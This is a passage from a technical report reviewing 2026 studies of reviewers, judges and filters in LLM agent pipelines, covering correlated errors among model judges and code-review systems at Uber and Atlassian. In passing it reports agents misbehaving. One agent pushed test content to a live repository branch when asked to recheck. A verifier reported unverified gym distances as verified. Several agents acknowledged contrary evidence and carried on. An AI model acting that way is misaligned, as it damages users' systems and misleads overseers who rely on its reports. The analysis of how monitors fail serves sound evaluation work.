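### What became of each rejection

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured these quantities in a pipeline with one worker and one reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions without seeing the reference answers. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and revised the solution once. Fixed code graded the result.

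The three reviewers were Gemini itself; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from a different family; and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| | No review | Gemini | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | – | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (of 52) | – | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repair: wrong answer became right | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage: right answer became wrong | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
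| Miscorrection: wrong answer became another wrong one | – | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change to a wrong answer | – | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change to a right answer | – | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The mid-tier reviewer from another family raised accuracy by 12 points (p = 0.0005). Gemini caught more of its own errors, but its six-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.146). The difference between the two reviewers could also be due to chance (p = 0.238).

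The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled token use. It often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct, and in one case it endorsed an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. Tanveer had shortened the reviewers' input because of a rate limit. With the longer original prompt, the same model mostly returned empty text, so another prompt might change this result too.

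Gemini's self-review did little visible damage only because Gemini kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that the reviewer rejected. In one of the other three cases, the reviewer rejected the correct answer, 17, with an irrelevant argument about circles, and Gemini changed it to 7. If Gemini had changed all 18, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% without any review. A worker that rarely revises its answers can therefore hide a bad reviewer. If an engineer later replaces that worker with a model that revises more readily, the same reviewer could start to lower accuracy.

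However, reluctance may not be the whole explanation. After a rejection, Gemini changed 78% of its wrong answers but only 17% of its right ones. Gemini may have kept an answer because it checked its work again and found the critique mistaken, though Tanveer treats an unchanged answer as a sign that Gemini ignored the critique. Tanveer also stresses that all three changes to right answers made them wrong, which was inevitable because each problem has only one right answer.

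The experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b did well because of its ability or because it came from a different model family, since it differed from Gemini in both. About 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which lowered its detection rate and may also have prevented some false rejections. The experiment also didn't test Gemini retrying without a critique, so part of the repair may be due to the second attempt alone.

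Tanveer claims in the paper's title that a reviewer's ability affects which answers it rejects rather than how well the worker repairs them. Tanveer supports this by comparing miscorrection rates of 39% and 43%, but these are shares of all rejections. As shares of the answers that Gemini changed, the rates are 66% after self-review and 50% after review by gpt-oss-20b. The samples are too small to establish a difference in repair, but they don't rule one out.

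### Wrong revisions and ignored critiques

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined revisions in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. The method was either a five-round debate among three agents or a single model's review of its own answer. In every combination, most of the changed answers were wrong (53% to 94%). Nilayam and colleagues counted any changed answer as a detected error, although a model may also change its answer by chance.

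They conclude that a detection rate alone is a poor measure of a checking stage, which agrees with the formula above. They also argue that more agents or rounds can't improve accuracy while most revisions are wrong, but this doesn't follow, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues think voting among the agents explains much of this.

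The share of revisions that start from a right answer matters more. Nilayam and colleagues put this below 2%, but one of their own results contradicts it. GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and changed 21.65% of them. About a third of the new answers were right, which would have raised accuracy by about 7 points if all the answers it changed had been wrong. Accuracy instead fell by 2 points, so the review must have replaced right answers on about 9% of the questions. Answers that the grading code couldn't read might explain some of this loss, but these made up less than 6%. The review therefore probably damaged much more sound work than the paper suggests.

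Good critiques can also go unused, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Precise but Uncoupled*. They ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems in two designs. One was a pipeline with fixed planner, executor and reviewer roles. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
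| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | about 400,000 | about 617,000 |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but solved fewer problems. Its executor ignored many useful critiques, though it also ignored more false ones. Both designs could try again after a grader rejected the submitted answer, which most working pipelines cannot do.

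To stop the executor from ignoring critiques, Yang and colleagues required it to acknowledge each one. Useful critiques then changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, down from 33.6% in the original pipeline, and accuracy fell to 82.5%. The executor could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer. Putting the critique directly into the executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline, even though useful critiques changed the answer only 22.7% of the time. Ignored critiques therefore can't be the only reason the pipeline did worse.

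### Agents that can test their own work

A terminal agent works through a command line, so it can run its solution and read the error messages. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ten such agents on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, with three runs per task. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment, and graded it. The grade showed whether the agent's first round of checks had reached the right conclusion.

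The agents checked 99.53% of their complete solutions, and 92.65% of their error signals were right. But they detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49.36% of the errors they correctly detected. Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed the check were correct.

Even so, average accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end, a gain of 25.4 points. Each agent's share of wrong first solutions, multiplied by its detection and repair rates, accounts for only about 18.5 of these points. The rest presumably came from errors that the first round of checks missed and later work fixed. The full 25.4-point gain may overstate the value of checking, because an agent that expects to test its solution can start with a rough draft.

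Repair rates ranged from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Models that detected more of their errors did not always finish with higher accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% of its wrong first solutions but finished with 26.6% accuracy, while GPT-5.5 detected only 50%, repaired three quarters of those, and finished with 78.7%. The errors a stronger model still makes are probably harder to notice, but it is better at fixing the ones it finds.

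Luo and colleagues then trained three Qwen models to get better at checking and repairing their own solutions. Each model produced a solution, and a stronger model showed how to check it and repair any errors. The training raised accuracy by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Part of the improvement came from better first solutions, although the training covered only checking and repair.

These agents checked their own work, so the study provides little evidence about whether critiques still help when one agent passes them to another. The runs were also labelled by three language models, each of which got between 77% and 87% entirely right on 20 runs whose labels people had corrected. Still, the results suggest that a concrete error message helps. In one run, a compiler error identified the line where a proof failed, and the agent fixed it on the next attempt.

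*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that tool-using agents missed 41% of the faults that came without an error message. The miss rate was 32 points lower for faults that came with one. A filter that can't repair a fault can therefore still help by adding an explicit error message. The message may not be enough for the agents to recover, though. When a tool they needed was missing, they recovered in only 39.9% of trials.

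### Errors that outlasted every response

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of these (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified.

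An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. In another 14, an agent only voiced doubts, and nobody acted on them. The researchers counted responses in 34 runs, usually retries or new plans. None completely removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

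Claude, a language model, did the annotation following a written protocol, and no people checked how consistently it did so. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those runs.

The study also covers only failed runs. If agents had found an error and fully removed it, the run would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Even in failed runs, the protocol records the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, so a fully repaired error could hardly be recorded. In several of these runs, agents did repair a different error that people had marked as decisive. The result is therefore good evidence about how repairs fail, but it doesn't measure how often agents repair errors. The 72% has a similar problem, because contrary evidence is easier to recognise once the outcome is known.

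The annotations also suggest that rolling back would often not be enough. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These are Claude's judgements, and the researchers didn't rerun any system with rollback.

In 26 of the 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialised agents, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, because it had no way to report that there was no answer. Fixed code found this by searching the raw records, so the finding doesn't depend on Claude. People who labelled these 25 runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator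 in 21 of them, most often the one that browsed the web. An engineer who relied on those labels would have added a filter after the wrong agent.

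## Do more filters keep adding reliability, and at what cost?

Suppose the 1,000 claims from the first section's example, 100 of them false, pass through three filters in a row instead of one. Used alone on all 1,000 claims, each filter would again catch 75% of the false ones and wrongly drop 5% of the true ones. If the filters make their mistakes independently, about 772 true claims and 2 false ones remain. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the second and third filters remove nothing more, leaving 855 true claims and 25 false ones.

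| | True claims left | False claims left | True claims lost per false claim caught by the last filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 855 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Two filters, independent mistakes | 812 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Three filters, independent mistakes | 772 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Three filters, identical mistakes | 855 | 25 | – |

Independent filters quickly remove false claims, but each also rejects some true ones, and these losses add up. The third filter drops about 41 true claims to catch fewer than five false ones, so it is worth adding only if a false claim does about nine times as much harm as a lost true one.

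The true claims disappear because any one filter can reject a claim. If the pipeline drops a claim only when at least two of the three filters reject it, independent filters leave about 893 true claims and 16 false ones, which is better than one filter on both counts. However, all three filters must then check every claim, whereas in a chain the later filters check only the claims that the earlier ones kept.

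Real filters are usually neither fully independent nor identical. Models trained on similar text tend to accept the same false statements, and filters that read the same evidence also inherit its errors. If an extraction wrongly gives the notice period as thirty days, three reviewers that compare the contract summary with it will all approve the wrong number, however different they are.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, give a simple formula for such cases. If one reviewer misses a share *ε* of the errors and the correlation between reviewers' mistakes is *ρ*, then *n* reviewers all miss a share of

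*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)*ε*ⁿ

With *ε* = 25% and *ρ* = 0.4, three filters leave 11 of the 100 false claims. Adding more filters shrinks only the second term, so at least 10 false claims always get through. The three numeric gates in the financial-report experiment all ran the same code, so they were close to the case of identical mistakes.

Another filter can even lower precision. Suppose none of the filters can detect 20 of the 100 false claims, and each filter catches nearly all of the others, so that the first still removes 75. If the filters drop true claims independently, precision is 97.2% after one filter, 97.6% after two and 97.5% after three. Almost all the false claims left after two filters are undetectable, so the third mostly removes true ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proves that, in general, another filter helps only if it accepts surviving correct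 items more often than surviving errors. In this example, the third filter accepts 95% of the surviving true claims and about 99% of the surviving false ones.

### How much do models' mistakes overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models). When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

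More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors 2.2 points more often, other things equal, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added about 5.5 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more (6.6 points) than accuracy (1.4 points). *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. A second reviewer from another vendor may therefore be less independent than an engineer expects, especially if both models are accurate.

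The 60% figure can't be used directly to calculate how much a second filter helps, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. The calculation needs the rate at which the second filter is wrong about items that the first one misjudged. Two reviewers that can only accept or reject always agree when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong verdict for each item. The random baseline is also too low, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others. But Kim and colleagues also tested a case closer to filtering, in which they graded models against another model's answers. The grading model overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes.

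Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap on individual items. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the most common one among 100 people. Kohli then applied a formula from survey statistics, which converts *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

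*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.39 between judges, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Five judges would already be equivalent to 2.0 on average, so the other four added very little. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent.

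Some of this overlap probably reflects legitimate disagreement. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so a judge marked wrong may have sided with a large minority of people. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy on these items when they are sorted into three levels of difficulty. The estimate rises to 13.5% with ten levels.

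Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models on the related task of choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

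Errors in the benchmark's labels may account for part of this. If 2% of the labels were wrong, accurate judges would all seem to fail on those same pairs, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2 between otherwise independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.56, so label errors at that level wouldn't explain most of it. Hossain and colleagues showed that wrong labels hardly affect their estimate for weaker judges, but a few bad labels matter less for those judges because they make so many errors of their own.

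Using models from different vendors made little difference in this test. The average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Between frontier models and small open-weight ones it was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models made many more errors, and the eleven-model panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different providers.

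Adding fixed rules to a model judge seems to improve reliability more than adding a second model judge. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran one set of rules and four model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions and counted how often each pair of filters missed the same bad action. Yang converts this into a number of layers, where two filters with independent misses count as two. Any two model judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. If each filter misses 25% of bad actions, 1.3 layers let through about 16% and two layers about 6%.

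| Filters combined | Actual number | Equivalent number of independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| Three frontier models from different providers (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Two model judges (Yang) | 2 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Fixed rules and one model judge (Yang) | 2 | 1.9–2.1 |

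The last two rows use a different measure from the first three, so they can only be compared roughly. The advantage of combining rules with a model also varied. On one collection of actions from a third party, where every filter missed most of the bad actions, the combination's miss rate was only about halfway between the rate expected if the filters missed the same actions and the rate expected if their misses were independent. In another test, Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rules' own miss rate by 20%, but the combination did not improve because the model judge already caught everything the new rules caught. Engineers should therefore test a new filter on the items that the existing ones miss, because its accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it will add.

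*VReAct* (2026), a pilot study, similarly recommends running rule-based gates everywhere, because they add almost no overhead and catch empty, malformed or repeated outputs. It recommends adding model reviewers only where well-formed but unsupported answers are likely.

### Filters that try to disprove each finding

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a long chain of varied filters in real use. Over 31 days, language-model agents searched for defects in seven targets, including security software, compilers and the C++ language standard. Such searches produce many plausible but false reports that waste maintainers' time, so Agarwal had agents try to refute each candidate finding at several stages.

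In Stage A, one agent argues that the candidate is a real vulnerability and two others try to refute it. The refuting agents see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't influence them. The candidate survives if neither finds a refutation based on the code and the first agent can describe a plausible attack. Stage B repeats this with two agents for and three against, one of them a more capable model. Stage C tests the candidate by running code and re-examines its severity. In Stage D, a model from a different family gets a short summary and criticises the finding independently.

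Of about 171 candidates, the reviews removed about 135 (79%). Stage A removed about 63% of all candidates, and Stage B about 42% of those that survived Stage A. Together these rates imply about 134 removals, which leaves about one for the critic from another model family, but Agarwal attributes about five to it. The figures combine several searches whose stages changed along the way, and some candidates seem to have entered late. In the two searches that used the final procedure from the start, the reviews removed 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

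A removal rate measures how strict a filter is, not whether its decisions are correct. The best evidence of accuracy is the findings that outsiders accepted, including four vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers (entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities) and eight merged security fixes without a CVE number. The paper lists more than 36 outcomes, but these aren't the same items as the about 36 candidates that survived filtering. Most of the outcomes are defects in specifications and compilers, many of them from the C++ work, which the 171 candidates don't include.

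Two cases went badly wrong, in opposite directions. The first was a supposed padding oracle in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A padding oracle is a leak that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered versions and watching how the software responds. Every assigned reviewer confirmed the finding, including a more capable model that acted as arbiter. Then another agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases, and found no difference that an attacker could observe. The reviewers had all assumed that an altered message with valid padding would reveal the real key, but it produces a wrong key, which fails the next check just as invalid padding does.

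The paper sometimes gives the number of mistaken reviewers as ten and sometimes as more than 80. According to its detailed account, the OpenSSL search used more than 80 agents in all, but ten of them reviewed this finding, so statements that over 80 agents endorsed it exaggerate the agreement. The case came before the final procedure and was the reason Agarwal made tests mandatory.

In the second case, the reviewers unanimously rejected an overflow in lcms2, a library for managing colours, because they thought triggering it would take a file of at least 174 MB, too large for a realistic attack. Another agent then searched for other combinations of dimensions and found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it. The finding became a confirmed vulnerability, CVE-2026-41254. A human had to override the reviewers because the procedure has no step that reopens rejected candidates. Agarwal didn't measure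 recall, so nobody knows how many of the other rejected candidates were real.

Agarwal concludes that unanimous agreement shouldn't by itself raise confidence in a finding. But in Kohli's larger sample, verdicts were right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed, compared with 72.0% for the panel's verdicts overall. That is still well short of the near-certainty that agreement among nine independent judges would provide.

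The study is also weak evidence for any particular stage. Agarwal ran the searches alone, defined the stages after most of the work was done, and assigned past removals to them without a second rater. Agarwal did not run an ablation, which would remove one stage at a time, so the results can't show whether the critic from another family or the second round of refutation was worth its computation. The first OpenSSL search used more than 80 agents and found no confirmed vulnerability, while about 15 agents later found two in libfuse, a file-system library. But libfuse may have had more vulnerabilities to find, and Agarwal had gained experience by then. The work cost about $250 in subscription fees, excluding Agarwal's time.

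### Checking close votes or unanimous ones

When several agents vote on a question and only some of the results can be checked, checking the closest votes first can be worse than checking at random if the agents share bad evidence. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) show this in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. The study calculates exact probabilities for nine agents that each vote yes or no, and uses no language models.

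Each of the nine workers normally errs 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, all nine receive the same misleading evidence, and each worker's error rate rises to 80%. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases overall, compared with 1.96% if there were no misleading evidence, so the shared evidence causes most of the errors. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict.

Suppose the verifier checks every vote of 5–4 or 6–3, which covers about a quarter of cases. The final error rate falls to 7.93%. Checking the same number of cases at random gives 9.06%. If the misleading evidence is more convincing and makes workers err 90% of the time, the order reverses:

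| Worker error with bad evidence | Cases checked | Final error, close votes checked | Final error, random checks | Final error, most valuable checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.15% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 24.06% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

As the evidence becomes more convincing, wrong votes shift from near ties to near unanimity. At 90%, all nine workers are wrong together in 3.9% of cases and right together in 12.1%, so almost a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Checking only close votes misses all of these errors, so the best policy in this setting is to check unanimous verdicts first.

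*JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that judge factual claims without consulting a source. When the judges agree to accept a claim but seem likely to miss the same errors, the system checks the claim against evidence.

A verifier helps little if it relies on the same bad evidence as the workers. When Krishnamaneni and Kurni made the verifier wrong in every case where the workers shared bad evidence, checking all the verdicts gave an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. In the contract pipeline, a fourth reader of the faulty extraction would add nothing, however capable it was, but checking the contract itself would settle the notice period.

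The model's main limitation is that the best policy depends on error rates that a team rarely knows. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest measuring these rates on a sample with trusted labels that includes both unanimous and close votes. The calculation also assumes that all checks cost the same and that workers err independently apart from the shared evidence. Agents built on the same language model would probably agree on wrong answers more often than the calculation assumes.

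### What an extra check costs

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. They tested seven models on about 30 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

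The designs included completion gates and independent review. A completion gate in this study reopens the work when the agent tries to finish and makes the same agent check it again, either by asking for a check or by rejecting the work outright. Independent review gives the work to a critic, the cheaper model Qwen3.7-Plus, which starts with a fresh context. The critic can run its own tests but can't change the work. It reports its findings to the agent, which makes the repairs.

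| | Terminal-Bench, gain in points | Cost relative to no added checks | SWE-bench, gain in points | Cost relative to no added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion gates that reject the work | 2.1–6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1–6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Early request to recheck | 4.8 | 1.13 | 4.1 | 1.20 |
| Independent review, four designs | 5.9–9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9–6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

The costs include the critic's work and the agent's repairs. On Terminal-Bench, independent review gave larger gains for less money than the gates that reject work. On SWE-bench, the best designs of each kind were about equally accurate, so independent review's advantage there is its lower cost. The expense seems to come mainly from rejection, although Zhang and colleagues advise against completion gates in general. An early request to recheck cost about as much as independent review on Terminal-Bench and gave a slightly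 smaller gain. A short instruction in the system prompt to test the work was cheaper still, gaining 3.3 points at 1.08 times the original cost and 3.9 points at 0.94 times.

An agent whose work is rejected may keep working without finding the fault, and it can also do damage. In one task, when asked to recheck its work, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test content to a live branch of a repository, left it there, and failed the task. The critic helped when it tested something the agent hadn't thought of. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern that missed dates placed before an internet address, and its own tests didn't cover that order. The critic tested that case, and the agent fixed the pattern.

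The study can't show which feature of independent review matters most, because the critic differs from the agent in model, context and role. The low cost of review depends on the critic's price. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs about a fifth as much per output token as Qwen3.7-Max, which ties with Qwen3.8-Max as the most expensive agent tested, but four times as much as DeepSeek V4-Flash. The researchers chose tasks where results could visibly improve or worsen, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary work.

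Zhang and colleagues then added more reviews to one of the four designs. The critic could review the revised work in another round, or several critics could review the same work at once and send the agent a combined report.

| Reviews on Terminal-Bench | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
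| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The further rounds and critics added at most 3.5 points, by the researchers' figures. Most of that gain came from the second round, which cost 14 cents more per attempt, or about $5 for each additional task solved. The third and fourth rounds together cost another 16 cents per attempt, or about $32 per additional task, and added only half a point, which may be chance. Four parallel critics did nearly as well as four rounds and cost 19% less because the agent revised its work once instead of after every round.

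The models behind these averages differed widely. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. The fall appears to be only two attempts out of 84, so it doesn't show that a second round harms Kimi, but there is no sign that it helps either. More checks also take more time. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program didn't clean up after a cancelled task, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before it could finish the repair.

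DIANOIA, the system that Yang, Li and colleagues built, also shows diminishing returns. Three agents propose solutions to a programming task, reviewers study the test results, and another agent combines everything into a final answer. Going from one reviewer per proposal to three raised accuracy on 500 Python tasks from 84.6% to 85.8% and used about 2.6 times as many tokens. The gain amounts to six tasks and could easily be due to chance. Extra reviewers may have added little because the reviewers already had the results of running the code.

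Rule-based gates use almost no computation, but each one can still block sound work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested such gates on agents that must follow a company's policies. With a cheap model, four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and six raised it to 46.0%. One gate, which checked whether an order could be cancelled, made 161 blocks, all correct. Another required the agent to read a record before changing it, and 20 of its 90 blocks were wrong. Results improved slightly when the researchers removed that gate, even though most of its blocks were correct.

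## Do filters help in deployed pipelines?

The most direct way to test whether a filter helps would be in a live pipeline. A company could send a random half of its work through the filter, let the other half bypass it, and count the faulty items that reach users in each half. It would also have to count the sound items that the filter removed. That takes more effort because users don't complain about items they never saw, so somebody has to read and judge a sample of the discarded items.

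Automated code review offers several well-documented examples of filters in daily use. A model reads a programmer's proposed code change and writes comments on possible faults. It usually writes too many, so later stages remove wrong, repeated and trivial comments before the programmer sees the rest. The report describes five companies' systems in detail below. None of the accounts contains the full comparison, though those of ByteDance and Kuaishou come fairly close. All five come wholly or partly from people who built or ran the systems, and a company has little reason to publish figures about a filter it abandoned.

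### From first draft to posted comment at Uber

*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes Uber's system of the same name, which reviews changes in the company's six main code repositories. The system first sets aside files that are rarely worth reviewing, such as configuration files and generated code. For the rest, it gives the model the changed code and nearby functions and definitions. Three assistants then write comments, one on bugs, one on breaches of Uber's coding conventions, and one on security holes.

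A second model gives each comment a confidence score. The system drops comments that score below a threshold, which Uber sets separately for each assistant, programming language and type of comment. A similarity filter merges overlapping comments. Finally, a classifier categorizes each comment, and the system suppresses the categories that programmers have found least useful. Comments about readability and style, for example, got consistently poor ratings.

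Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers mark 75% of the comments as useful and that programmers address 65% of them, compared with 51% of human reviewers' comments. These figures describe the whole system, so they can't show what the filters contribute.

The usefulness rating comes from engineers who choose to click a link under the comment. AI Engineer's *Building uReview* (2026), a summary and transcript of a talk by Will Bond and Ameya Ketkar of Uber, reports that about 10% of comments get any feedback. If the share was similar in 2025, engineers left about 90% of comments unrated.

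Uber runs uReview five more times on the final version of the code to decide whether a programmer has addressed a comment. The comment counts as addressed if none of the five runs produces a similar one, with some adjustment for deleted code. Roy Choudhary and colleagues chose five runs because a single run might overlook a fault that is still there. But the method could also count a wrong comment as addressed when nobody acted on it. If a model has a one-in-five chance of reporting a particular nonexistent fault in each run, all five reruns will omit it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

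The 51% for human reviewers is a stricter measure because it counts only comments that the developer who wrote the change both considered a bug report and addressed. People also use review comments to ask questions or discuss the design, which would lower their score. The 14-point difference therefore doesn't show that uReview's comments are better.

The post also gives inconsistent figures for the number of changes, about 65,000 per week in one place and 65,000 per month in another. The monthly figure fits better with the post's report that uReview processes over 10,000 commits per week, excluding configuration files.

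The closest test of the filter that Uber reports compares graders on changes whose faults people had already labelled. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the comments, the system did best with o4-mini as the grader. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 4.5 points lower with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The choice of grader therefore matters, but Uber gives no score for the system without one.

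In the 2026 talk, Ketkar reported that programmers address around 67% of the roughly 25,000 comments per week, and almost three quarters of those about serious issues. Comparing before and after, he also said that costs were 60% lower and "quality and accuracy" about 70% higher than with a naive implementation. He didn't define either quality or accuracy, and he attributed the improvement to better monitoring and evaluation, not to the filters specifically.

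### Counting fixes

Other companies also judge comments by whether the code changes afterwards. Atlassian describes a code reviewer, Rovo Dev, that has two filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the comments, and GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, removes those that are factually wrong about the change. A small trained classifier then removes comments unlikely to lead to a fix. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, counts a comment as successful if any line it flagged changes later.

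| | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Five reruns don't repeat the comment | 65% | 51% (different definition) |
| Atlassian | The code changes after the comment | 38.7% | 44.5% |
| ByteDance, code in Go | A flagged line changes later | 26.7% at its peak | 35–46% |

Uber is the only company to report that programmers act on the AI's comments more often than on people's, and it is also the only one that defines acting on a comment differently for the two. The measures also differ too much between companies to rank the systems. A programmer may change a line for reasons unrelated to the comment, or leave a correct comment for later. More importantly, these rates cover only the comments that passed the filter, so a filter that passed one comment a week, about an obvious spelling mistake, could score close to 100%.

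Atlassian's classifier makes this problem worse because the company trained it to predict the same outcome it uses to measure success. The training data consisted of more than 50,000 earlier comments, each labelled by whether the code changed afterwards. In an undated post, Atlassian says the classifier, which it calls the comment ranker, reads only the comment's text, not the code. It can learn what kinds of comments programmers act on, but it can't check whether a particular comment is true. It could also learn to rank easy fixes above important ones.

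Atlassian reports that the ranker helped raise the share of comments followed by a fix to 40–45%, while the system posted comments about as often as before. The post doesn't give the share before the ranker, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The post also shows that a filter can deteriorate when its input changes. When Atlassian extended the reviewer from a few repositories to all its repositories, the share fell from about 40% to 33%. Retraining the ranker on about five times as many comments brought the share back to about 40%. Switching the model that writes the comments from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet caused no such drop, so the filter seems to have been more sensitive to new kinds of code than to a new model.

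The company's most striking figures are a 30.8% reduction in the median time to complete a change and a 35.6% reduction in comments written by people. Both are reported for the introduction of the whole reviewer, so they don't isolate the effect of its filters. The ranker post, however, presents the time saving as a comparison between changes whose issues the agent resolved and changes that people resolved. The agent may have handled easier changes.

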